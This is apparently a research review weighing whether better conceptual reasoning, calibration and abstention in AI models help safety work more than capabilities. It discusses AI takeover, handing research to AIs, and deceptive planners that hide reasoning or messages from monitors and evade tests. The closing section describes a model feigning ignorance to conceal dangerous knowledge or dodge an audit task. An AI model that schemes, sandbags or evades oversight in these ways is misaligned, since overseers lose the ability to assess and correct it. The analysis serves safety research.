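Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs could automate safety work in 30 months and overpower their developers in 33, a gap of three months. If a new training method brings the first date forward by three months and the second by one, the gap grows to five months. If it brings both dates forward by three months, the gap stays the same. The test can therefore favour a method that makes models more capable overall, as long as it brings the useful abilities forward by more than the dangerous ones.

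Greenblatt and Stastny expect a wider gap to help mainly by giving AIs more time to solve safety problems before the dangers arrive, and by letting developers use a weaker model for that work. If one missing skill holds up safety research, a developer may have to keep scaling until a much larger model happens to acquire it. That model may also be better at reasoning that nobody can see, which makes hidden misalignment more likely. A takeover may not require all the same skills as safety work, so they also consider it possible, though unlikely, that AIs will take over before they can automate that work.

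### What a handoff requires

The test matters most to people who expect a handoff, in which AIs do nearly all the safety research, build and align their own successors, and make strategic decisions without humans checking most of the work. Greenblatt and Stastny consider this very risky and would much rather gain more time. But if a company has very little time and can't get more, they think a handoff is probably its best option.

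The work would include questions such as how to respond to a rival's AI, or which safety problems a new kind of model will raise. No experiment can settle these in time. Experts may also need almost as long to check an AI's answer as to work it out themselves, which could be years for a large project. The AIs therefore need good judgement about evidence and arguments ("epistemics") as well as programming skill.

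AIs could improve many of their other skills after the handoff, but they need these from the start. Deciding which new abilities an AI can safely acquire is itself a hard strategic question, and an AI with poor judgement might get it wrong.

Greenblatt and Stastny guess that the level of top human experts would be enough. They name four well-known figures in the field who disagree sharply with one another, and think any one of them would probably have good enough judgement. The first AIs would not have to be perfect, because they could make their successors wiser and better aligned. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, Greenblatt and Stastny put the chance of success at over 90%, though they put a question mark after the figure.

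This optimism depends on an assumption they mostly take for granted, that developers have already made sure the AIs aren't deceptive planners. That is a large assumption, because they also think deceptive AIs probably account for most of the risk that remains when a careful developer has months to spare.

### Why they prefer a weaker model

Greenblatt and Stastny would hand off to a model that is only slightly above the minimum ability needed and no smarter than top human experts. They expect a smarter model to be more likely to scheme, harder to oversee, harder to control during training, and more dangerous if stolen.

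A smarter model would save little time. Suppose people need three months to prepare a handoff, and the AIs then do work that would take people 20 months. The whole project takes four months with a model that works 20 times as fast as people, and slightly over three with one that works 500 times as fast.

The plan could fail if good judgement in fields with little data requires an AI to learn as efficiently as the best human experts. Such an AI could study far more material than anyone can in a lifetime and might soon become superhuman at most things, so no weak model would be fit for a handoff. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that a handoff doesn't require learning this efficiently, but they aren't confident.

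The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, would rather have more time first. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One of the authors would still mostly hand the remaining problems to AIs at the end, and concedes that AIs may not become philosophically competent enough by default. A supplement, the Alignment Roadmap, covers the case of a responsible company with much less time, but its authors call it a very rough draft.

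### How better conceptual reasoning could lower total risk

Take a fairly responsible company that is a few months ahead of its rivals. It might lose control of its own AI, or the AI might fail to deal in time with outside risks, such as a reckless competitor. Adding these two risks together gives a rough figure for the total. The company can adjust three things:

- **The time it spends on training a larger model.** A larger model can do more conceptual work, but it is better at scheming and perhaps more inclined to do so. Training it also uses up the company's lead.
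- **The division of the remaining time between testing and use.** Longer testing makes it less likely that the company will rely on a deceptive planner, but leaves the AI less time to manage outside risks.
- **How closely people check the AI's work.** Close checking protects the company from a deceptive model but slows the work down.

The size of the task may leave people little time to check the work. Suppose a rival is three months away from an AI that rapidly improves itself, and dealing with this safely would take people 25 years of research. The work then has to go 100 times faster. If people had to follow and check all of it, they might manage a tenfold gain. Unchecked AIs could think perhaps 50 times as fast as people, and 100,000 of them might work day and night in place of 1,000 researchers, so a hundredfold gain is at least conceivable. Supporters conclude that the company should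 hand the research to AIs, using a model weak enough for its test results to be believable. All these figures are guesses. If the task needed only two years of research, an eightfold gain would be enough, and the case for removing the checks would mostly disappear.

Now suppose that outside researchers give the company a way to improve conceptual reasoning. The company can reach the level it needs with a smaller model, finish training earlier, and use the time it saves for testing and for managing outside risks. These invented figures show how the result depends on the company's response:

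| What the company does | Loss of control | Outside risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off without the improvement | 12% | 10% | 22% |
| Hands off a smaller model with the improvement | 7% | 8% | 15% |
| Hands off an equally large model with the improvement | 15% | 8% | 23% |
| Never hands off, without the improvement | 4% | 18% | 22% |
| Never hands off, with the improvement | 6% | 18% | 24% |

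A company might hand off work to an equally large model because it fixed the date in advance and trains the largest model it can by then, or because it wants to race. Either way, it gets a model with better judgement, including about how to deceive people, but without any of the safety of a smaller model. If the company never hands off work, the speed of its human checkers limits how much gets done. Better reasoning then does little to reduce outside risks, but it could still help a deceptive model.

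Other assumptions could fail too. Larger models might scheme less if they learn from fewer examples, because developers could then choose and grade each example more carefully. Strategic skill would also help a company's leaders or a government seize power illegally, and they could remove the safeguards meant to stop them. And if a hasty handoff ends in disaster, it removes any chance that the competitor will fail or that governments will intervene.

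The argument is therefore much stronger for a company that has committed to stop scaling once its models reason well enough. Without that commitment, outside researchers who improve its models' reasoning can't know whether their work will lead the company to build a smaller model or just make its next model more dangerous.

### How much would carry over to scheming

Better conceptual reasoning could help a deceptive planner think about its values and find ways around tests. Supporters expect only part of the gain to carry over to scheming, which also requires other skills. These may include reasoning without writing it down, hiding messages in ordinary text, or disguising the activity inside the model's own network. Practice in philosophy probably does little to improve these skills.

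Supporters also compare two models with the same conceptual ability, one that got it from special training and the other from its size. They expect the larger model to be better at hidden reasoning, so they consider the smaller one safer even if some of its training carries over to scheming.

That comparison is fair if the company would otherwise have built the larger model. But the missing skills protect people mainly before the handoff, while they still examine the model's reasoning. Once nobody checks most of the work, a deceptive planner needs to hide much less and can use its strategic ability freely. The smaller model is safer mostly because tests are more likely to expose any deception before the handoff.

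An AI might also be misaligned but too incoherent or short-sighted to notice that its goals conflict with people's. Better reflection could then lead it to discover the conflict and start scheming. If most misaligned AIs are like this, developers should want as little conceptual reasoning as possible at any given level of general capability.

One reply is that an AI fit for a handoff will have to reflect on its values eventually, because its work may amount to decades of human thought. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want an AI that would still endorse its values after long reflection. If there is a conflict, it is better for the AI to find it early, while it is too weak to succeed at scheming and still writes out its reasoning. This reply holds only if overseers read that reasoning and act on what they find, since otherwise the training just produces a schemer sooner.

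### Wrong answers that look right

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski argues for better reasoning on grounds that don't depend on the timing test. He starts from John Wentworth's argument that low-quality AI output, or "slop", is more likely to lead to disaster than scheming is. In this scenario, a company asks its AI how to make superintelligence safe and gets a convincing but wrong plan. The company then builds superintelligence, believing it has solved the problem.

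Demski's evidence came partly from asking models for mathematical proofs. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and OpenAI's o1 made mistakes that took him longer to find. This evidence is now dated, as the OpenAI model's result in discrete geometry shows. His concern is more persuasive for questions that nobody can check, where it is still easier to train a model to sound right than to be right.

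He imagines such a model's abilities as a plateau that ends in a cliff. The model does very well on tasks that are easy to test, so people assume it does well on harder ones too, and neither they nor the model notices where its competence stops. He wants models to recognise the limits of their knowledge and to use what they know wherever it is relevant.

Demski accepts that this would probably speed up AI development. He compares the industry to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff sooner or later. Magic shoes would make the teenager faster, but also wiser and quicker to react. He might reach the cliff sooner, but he would be more likely to stop in time. Demski would give him the shoes if his survival matters more than how long he remains a teenager.

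If Demski is right, an improvement can leave the gap between the two dates unchanged and still be worthwhile, because developers make fewer mistakes. But he adds that the improvement must not make scheming much more likely. It also matters whether companies listen when their AI tells them it doesn't know how to proceed safely. If they would ignore such warnings, he agrees that it is a bad idea to share with them almost any discovery useful for capabilities.

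### Strategic competence

Another proposal is to make AIs good enough at strategy to recognise that improving themselves rapidly is too dangerous, and to help people arrange a pause. This may be easier than making them good at philosophy, because researchers have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and can build up to it from smaller strategic tasks that are easier to train for. The plan also doesn't require anyone to hand control to AIs.

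It does require the AIs to be reasonably well aligned. Its supporters acknowledge that a misaligned AI could use the same strategic competence to take over. H, the break-even rule's term for the added risk from a misaligned AI, is probably higher for strategy than for calibration, because planning against opponents is closer to what a takeover requires.

Good advice may also change little. Many people already think that building superintelligence soon is unwise, but they lack the power to coordinate everyone else. And companies may not want the advice. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that an honest AI with good judgement might tell employees that their company has been reckless, which gives the company a reason to train the AI not to. The company might also decide that its AI is biased towards safety and ignore its advice to slow down.

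### The case against bringing it forward

Opponents argue that safety research and AI development share bottlenecks. Models judge evidence badly, handle messy questions poorly and become unreliable when there are no known answers to train on. These weaknesses slow safety research, but they also slow AI development, where someone has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. Fixing them could therefore speed up both.

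In a discussion under *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, one commenter imagined work that brings useful abilities forward by three days and dangerous ones by one. A critic thought the ratio was closer to one to one, because the main obstacle to superintelligence is AI's inability to understand complex, unfamiliar subjects correctly. Overcoming that, in the critic's view, is much the same as not producing slop. If so, safety researchers gain nothing by hurrying, since AI developers will deliver the same ability later, with the same amount of time left to use it before dangerous abilities arrive.

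The critic thought an early improvement could lengthen that time only if a second obstacle were holding back superintelligence today and would weaken later. The obvious candidate is computing power. If AIs acquired good judgement while chips were still scarce, developers might need longer to turn it into superintelligence. The critic doubted this because they believed the world already has more than enough computing power. People who expect superintelligence to need far more chips have a better reason to want conceptual reasoning early.

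There is some reason to expect conceptual reasoning to help safety more than capabilities. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates five fields of safety research and five of capabilities research on how easily AI could speed them up. On a ten-point scale, the capabilities fields average 6.45 and the safety fields 5.21. The main reason is again that progress on safety is harder to measure. Work on training efficiency scores 9.12 for clear feedback, while alignment theory scores 1.38. If safety research lags mostly because it lacks feedback, AIs that reason well without feedback should help it catch up. The paper therefore recommends accelerating philosophical thinking, forecasting and threat modelling (working out in advance how things could go wrong).

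These ratings are rough, since their author spent about a week on the question and drew partly on the opinions of AI models. One commenter expected long tasks to become a bigger obstacle for capabilities research than for safety research. If a new model can do most tasks that take a week, developers need longer tasks to find out whether the next model is better, whereas much alignment research can continue with short ones.

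The likely training methods add to the concern about shared bottlenecks. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training models on tasks that are hard but possible to score, such as forecasting and games with uncertain rules, hoping the skill will transfer to conceptual questions. But if the skill transfers that far, as the experiments with logic puzzles suggest it might, it could also transfer to AI development.

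Even when the gap widens, an earlier dangerous date hurts work that depends on calendar time. In the earlier example, the gap grew from three months to five, but the dangerous date moved from month 33 to month 32. If a system for verifying how much computing power each country uses took 33 months to build, it would now arrive a month too late. Campaigns for a pause face the same problem. AI may not help them much either, because the companies that oppose a pause would have the best models and the most computing power.

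Opponents also think trustworthiness will be scarcer than conceptual skill. Today's models flatter users and sometimes depart from the principles their developers set. Conceptual skill may come with scale, or from companies' efforts to give models better research judgement, but nobody knows how to make a model reliably trustworthy. Work on alignment might therefore do at least as much as work on conceptual reasoning to make a handoff safe, with fewer side effects. Greenblatt and Stastny partly agree, since they expect deceptive AIs to account for most of the remaining risk at a careful company. On the default path, though, they think somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that lack the alignment, wisdom or competence for the job. Better conceptual reasoning would reduce part of that risk.

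Some supporters reply that a few outsiders can hardly speed up an industry that already spends billions. But this is hard to reconcile with the beliefs that the same outsiders can quickly improve conceptual reasoning and that conceptual reasoning overlaps with general capability. Supporters need to explain why companies would neglect a useful skill that is fairly easy to improve.

### What developers will supply anyway

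The best candidate is that companies concentrate on what they can measure quickly. They have strong incentives to make AIs good at AI development and at following instructions on short tasks that customers can check. They have much less incentive to improve judgement on questions where nobody will learn the answer for years. They also gain little by removing a deceptive planner, which may look as good as an honest model or better.

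Greenblatt and Stastny still expect commercial work to solve a reasonable part of the problem. Many valuable tasks are fairly hard to check, and the methods companies develop for them might also work for philosophy and strategy. But companies might instead train almost entirely on easily checked tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder-to-check ones. Models might then become extremely capable before their judgement is good enough for a handoff, which is the order the timing test is meant to avoid.

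Caspar Oesterheld's project at Redwood Research has begun to measure how conceptual reasoning improves. Nobody can grade a model's final answer on free will or utilitarianism, so the researchers ask the model to judge individual arguments. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected short texts that defend a position and criticisms of those texts, then had experts rate the criticisms.

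One text is meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts considered this objection almost worthless, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. They rated a different objection highly, that calling all her beliefs true already assumes that people ought to do what she thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of the first objection at 0.9 out of 1, while the experts' ratings ranged from 0 to 0.1.

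In those early tests, more generally capable models tended to judge arguments better, but letting a model reason at length before answering usually did not help. This suggests that the skill depends on general capability, and that the reasoning methods developed for mathematics and programming did not carry over well at first.

The project's larger follow-up study, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), combines three tests. The judging of arguments, now with 1,461 criticisms, counts for 60% of the index. Questions on decision theory and a test of whether a model's judgements are logically consistent count for 20% each. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the argument score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't fully agree, the researchers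 estimate that the best achievable argument score is about 85. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, so the index has a ceiling of about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. The scores of the companies' most capable models had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling on the argument test in about a year. Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly.

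This is evidence that companies will develop much of the measured skill without outside help. It weakens the claim that conceptual reasoning is neglected, but the index may overstate how well models reason conceptually. So far it measures how well models judge arguments, and a handoff would also require them to produce good ones. One researcher rated nearly all the criticisms, so a model could partly be learning to share her opinions. Cooper and colleagues also warned in 2025 that the style of the criticisms in the dataset gives clues to their quality, since the long ones they wrote themselves were almost always strong.

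Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each lead their company's models on many other benchmarks, but another model from the same company scores higher on the conceptual reasoning index. Companies' training choices may therefore affect this skill separately from general capability, which would give outside researchers something to work on.

A rising score also cannot settle the timing test, because the result depends partly on when the dangerous abilities arrive. Researchers would have to train a model specifically on conceptual reasoning and see whether it improves more at safety research than at AI development or at evading its overseers. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a notice for prospective research fellows, mentions that the project tries training methods to raise scores on its tests. The August 2026 announcement reports only how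 existing models perform.

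## Calibration and abstention

Conceptual reasoning overlaps heavily with general capability. Calibration looks easier to separate from capability, because even a weak model can accurately estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. But whether more capable models are also better calibrated depends on which of two common scores researchers use.

### How the score decides the verdict

Calibration error, the more direct score, measures the gaps between confidence and success rate in groups of answers with similar confidence. Expected calibration error averages these gaps over all answers. The root-mean-square (RMS) version squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

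The Brier score, where lower is better, needs no groups. It averages the squared gap between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Suppose a model has confidence c in a group of answers and gets a share a of them right. Its Brier score for the group is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right, (a − c)², is the squared calibration error. The other, a(1 − a), is the refinement term, and it doesn't depend on the stated confidence at all. It is largest when half the answers are right, and it falls to zero as the group becomes all right or all wrong. Here are three imaginary models:

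| Model | Share right | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | Always 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| C | 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 0.9 on the first half, 0.3 on the rest | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

B has the best Brier score, although A's confidence is exactly right and B's is too high. A company could replace A with B and announce better calibration when the model had only become more accurate. Refinement is also more than accuracy. Model C gets 60% of its answers right, like A, and is just as well calibrated, but its confidence is higher on the answers that are more likely to be right, so an overseer would much rather have C.

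Ren and colleagues measured how closely each score follows accuracy. Across chat models tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. The correlations were 98.6% and 2.5% for base models, and 98.5% and 15.2% for image classifiers. Results on other exams did not differ much. Ren and colleagues concluded that the Brier score is fine for comparing two techniques on the same model but highly misleading for comparing different models, where they recommend RMS calibration error.

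That advice avoids the problem in the comparison of A and B, but A and C do equally well on RMS error. So the score that passes the correlation test doesn't measure the most useful part of the property, much like specificity in the R-Judge results.

The low correlation may also not carry over to confidence that models state in words, because Ren and colleagues used the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options. If a model states complete certainty in every answer, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, 1 − a. The error then shrinks whenever the model becomes more accurate, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

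### Overconfident models

Training a model to be an assistant tends to make its calibration worse. In Ren and colleagues' data, RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) points to one likely cause in RLHF, which trains models on human ratings. The reward models that stand in for human raters gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words of certainty 0.82, and statements with words of doubt −1.86. Human raters also marked down doubt, but they slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. So RLHF may teach models to leave out phrases like "I think" even though raters don't favour expressions of certainty.

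Newer models are often overconfident too. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared average stated confidence with accuracy on science questions and found that almost all the models, including leading commercial ones, stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. However, Claude Opus 4.6 got 83.8% of its answers right with a calibration error of only 0.027, so at least one very capable model was well calibrated on this kind of question. The paper's phrase "scaling law of miscalibration" therefore overstates its results.

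They attribute much of the overconfidence to on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher copy of itself. Both copies see the question, but only the teacher sees extra material, such as the correct solution. Training pulls the student's output towards what the teacher would have written, which improves the student's reasoning. But a teacher that has seen the solution is nearly certain, and the student learns to sound equally certain without having seen it.

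Results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, show how a gain in capability can look like a gain in calibration. Before this training, the model's average stated confidence was 89.7% and its accuracy was 31.0%, a gap of 58.7 points. After one version of the training, the gap shrank to 12.9 points because accuracy rose to about 81%, while average confidence also rose, to 93.5%.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to have the student model attempt each question several times without help, then replace the stated confidence in the training example with the model's success rate, leaving the reasoning unchanged. With this change, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence averaged 77.0%, 3.3 points below its accuracy, which stayed at about 80%. The remedy worked less well for another open model, Olmo-3-7B, whose overconfidence fell from 31.9 points to 22.7.

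### Rewarding accurate confidence

The usual way to train reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from that reward. If q is the stated confidence, the model gets

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives a confidence of 100%, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.2. If it gives a confidence of 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. In general, a model whose confidence matches its chance p of being right scores p² on average. It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and giving the true chance as its confidence.

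The reward needs both parts. If only calibration counted, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that some earlier methods left this loophole open. A logarithmic penalty would reopen it because the penalty has no upper limit, so an honestly uncertain answer could be penalized more than a deliberately wrong one.

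They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions lacked one of the two relevant paragraphs and another third lacked both, so the model often didn't have the facts it needed to be sure of its answer.

| Reward in training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
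|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the middle row has a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. After calibration training, a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time. If these tests are a fair sample of general capability, that capability barely changed, so almost all of the calibration gain counts as a differential benefit. However, the calibration error on unfamiliar tests is still large, at 0.21.

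Zhang and colleagues object that methods like this one make models overcautious and sacrifice accuracy. The table gives little support for that, but another experiment by Damani and colleagues supports it. Before calibration training on mathematics problems, they had one copy of the model imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. That copy ended up the best calibrated, but its accuracy on tests outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model, 52.5% for the copy rewarded only for right answers, and 50.9% for the copy that had calibration training without the imitation stage. Damani and colleagues suspect that imitation made the model forget other skills. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their verdict on this one needs independent confirmation. *RL-ARC* (2026) also builds a Brier penalty into the reward, draws on the confidence a model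 expresses while reasoning, and aims to avoid a substantial loss of accuracy.

The dual-use question depends partly on whether such training gives a model new knowledge of its limits or only teaches it to report what it already has. Damani and colleagues examined the probabilities that the overconfident model in the middle row had assigned to the words of its own answers. On HotpotQA, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones 72% of the time, slightly better than the calibrated model's stated confidence, so the overconfident model already had the information but didn't express it. On the six other tests, the calibrated model did better, with 68% against 60%, so it may have learned something new as well.

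If training mostly improves the confidence a model reports, a deceptive planner gains less from it than the earlier arithmetic suggests, which assumed that the planner's own estimates improve. Suppose the training lowers the risk of disaster by 4 per thousand if the model is aligned (B) and raises it by only 1 per thousand, instead of 12, if it is not (H). The break-even rule then favours the training as long as the probability of misalignment is below 80%, up from 25%. But a model might not be able to plan with information that exists only in its word probabilities, and learning to state that information could make it usable for planning. The experiment did not test planning or deception, so it cannot rule this out.

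Calibration can also directly improve capability. A common technique is to have a model answer the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Damani and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy across seven tests than the plain vote. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses estimates of a model's chance of success to decide how much computing power to allocate to each question. It also suggests that systems could use the same estimates to abstain or ask for human oversight when they are unlikely to succeed. A developer who trains a model for one of these uses therefore also gets the other.

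### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper with three OpenAI authors, describes asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

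Some of a model's false answers start in pretraining. A person's birthday, for example, follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other facts. According to Kalai and colleagues, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will probably give false dates for at least a fifth of them. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the tests developers use to judge their models discourage this.

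Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore gets a higher score on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever its guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains false claims.

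Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right, so it scores 76 and ranks higher on the leaderboard, even though it gave 24 false answers and the first model gave none.

The proposed remedy is to penalise mistakes and to state the penalty in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns on average

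p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The preprint prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) With the 3-point penalty, the cautious model in the example still scores 70, and the guessing model falls to 76 − 24 × 3 = 4.

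Exams, including some earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers, and so have specialised tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty in the mainstream benchmarks that companies compete on, because one more hallucination test cannot outweigh dozens of tests that reward guessing. They also want each test to state the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. Without a stated threshold, a model that guesses more and a model that abstains more each score higher under some penalty, so neither is better overall. With one, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold, which they call behavioural calibration. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version in *Nature*, calls such tests "open-rubric" evaluations.

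This account predicts that greater capability alone will not stop hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, notes that no model of any size will reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no answer. It adds that small models can also avoid hallucinations by abstaining.

### Measuring abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal taste or concern something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary fact, as when a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

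The benchmark's main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out the missing fact counts as abstaining. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, so the benchmark also contains answerable questions. The models seldom abstained on those. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

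Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a medical dataset, and no model was best on every dataset. The Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed almost the same on average. More accurate models abstained more on mathematics problems with missing facts, but less on questions about events after their training.

Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models' abstention was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even in mathematics and science, where they excel. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

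Comparing successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, helps locate the cause. Training the model to imitate good answers and to learn from people's preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing facts. The next stage, which rewarded answers that a computer could check, reduced abstention. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, because that kind of training never rewards admitting ignorance.

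The reasoning models often detected the problem and expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their answers, but they then invented the missing fact and gave a definite reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, yet fail to abstain when it isn't. They seem to lack the propensity to abstain more than the ability to recognize when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a simple instruction describing when not to answer raised abstention without causing many needless refusals, although they doubt that it fixes how the models reason about uncertainty.

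These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, but some newer models behave similarly. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 instructions for a robot, each with an image of the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, in 39.0% of cases, and Qwen 3.5 27B least, in 9.2%. A Google model built specifically for robots abstained in 16.5%. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when an instruction mentioned something that wasn't in the scene, but only 2.6% of the time when it could refer to more than one object. A robot asked for "the cup" when there were several would therefore usually pick one. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions abstained about equally often, and they abstained less when they reasoned harder.

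*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a different reward can reverse this decline, so it isn't an unavoidable effect of reasoning. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies an idea close to Kalai and colleagues' during training. One sentence in each prompt states the reward for abstaining, between 0.2 and 0.8, so a single model can learn to answer boldly or cautiously on request. The paper evaluates the method on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% are unanswerable.

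AbstentionBench is an imperfect test of such training because it sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) separates questions that nobody could answer from well-posed questions that a particular model would get wrong. Saying "I don't know" to the second kind spares the user a wrong answer, but AbstentionBench counts it as a needless refusal. A more capable model has fewer questions of the second kind to abstain on, but greater capability doesn't supply the information missing from an unanswerable question.

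### Who gains from an admitted doubt

Flagging doubtful answers can help an overseer a lot even if the model's answers are no more accurate than before. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and an overseer has time to check 200. If the model assigns 80% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but she has to check at random and will find about 40 mistakes. If it instead assigns 40% confidence to 200 answers and 90% to the other 800, and both figures are accurate, she can check the 200 doubtful answers and find 120 mistakes, which reduces the number she misses from 160 to 80.

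Abstention may help agents that act in the world more than models that only answer questions, because a wrong action can be harder to undo than a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit* cites a 2025 study by Bonagiri and colleagues in which tool-using agents became substantially safer, and only slightly less helpful, when instructed to quit if unsure. A robot that asks which cup its owner means is also safer without being more skilled.

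The overseer loses part of this gain if she responds by checking less. A company that trusts the flags might stop checking the other 800 answers, or let the model act on them unsupervised. It would miss the 80 mistakes among them, and a deceptive model could exploit the lack of checks. The safety benefit depends on the company using the flags to choose which answers to check, without checking fewer overall.

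Companies have their own reasons to want models whose confidence is reliable. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, complains that AI tools misjudge their own confidence, which makes them less useful. Customers in medicine or law would presumably pay for a model that declines to answer when it is unsure. But most published comparisons penalize this reliability. The guessing model scored six points higher on the leaderboard, and raters who dislike hedged answers also discourage models from expressing doubt. Calibration is a better example of neglect than conceptual reasoning, where scores are rising quickly without outside help.

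That neglect may not last. Kalai and colleagues' argument came largely from inside OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.6's low calibration error suggests that a developer can get good results when it tries, perhaps even without much effort. If the main benchmarks adopt explicit penalties for wrong answers, competition will favour abstention, and outside researchers will only have made the change happen sooner. Changing how leaderboards grade answers is also an unusually safe intervention, because it needs no new training technique that could be reused to make models more capable.

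The effect on timing is harder to judge. Better confidence estimates could also speed up AI development, because they help agents use computing power well and notice mistakes that can ruin a long task. But they would help automated safety research at least as much, because researchers there often have no quick test for mistakes and depend on the AI to report its uncertainty.

### Abstaining to hide an ability

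A model can lie by claiming not to know something. Suppose a model knows a good deal about biological weapons but answers "I don't know" to the exam questions that would reveal this. Its developers would underestimate the danger and release it with weaker safeguards. A deceptive planner could also use false uncertainty to avoid a task. If its overseers asked it to look for flaws in another AI's code, it could claim that it isn't sure enough to judge.

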